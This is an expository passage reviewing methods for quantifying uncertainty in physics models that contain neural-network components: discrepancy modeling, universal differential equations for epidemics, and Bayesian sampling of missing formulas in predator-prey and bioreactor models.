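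Measuring several outputs, or the same system under different conditions, can separate a parameter from the discrepancy. Restricting δ can also help. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) makes δ depend on two energies that the physics model computes along the way, instead of on the original inputs. The resulting parameter estimates were tighter than those from a fit without any discrepancy, which the paper interprets as a sign of less confusion between the parameters and the discrepancy. Tightness alone is not strong evidence of this, because tight estimates can still be wrong.

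*Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations* (Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of estimating uncertainty when a network is part of a differential equation. In the main test, a network supplies the changing infection rate in an epidemic model, and the data are 30 measurements of infected and recovered people. When few people are infected or susceptible, the infection rate hardly affects the data, so many different curves fit. Training thousands of networks from different starting points and keeping the best ones gave a wide band of possible rates there. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws parameter settings in proportion to their probability given the data, took five to seven days instead of 4 to 12 hours, but it was the only method that also gave good predictions for an epidemic with a different starting state. Variational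 inference, a faster approximation, gave bands that missed the true numbers of people in the unmeasured groups.

Strouwen (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics*, estimates uncertainty about the formula itself. The method trains a network inside the predator-prey equations, then samples formulas that match the network's output. Of ten samples for the effect on the prey, nine contained the product xy, and one was a sum of separate terms in x and y. The method compares the formulas with the trained network instead of the measurements, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the network is right.

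Strouwen also tested the method on a simulated bioreactor, where the unknown is how fast microbes grow at each concentration of food. With a feeding schedule designed to reveal this relationship, nearly all the sampled formulas had the same general form as the true one. With a random schedule, the samples were a wide range of unfamiliar functions that fitted the true curve poorly.
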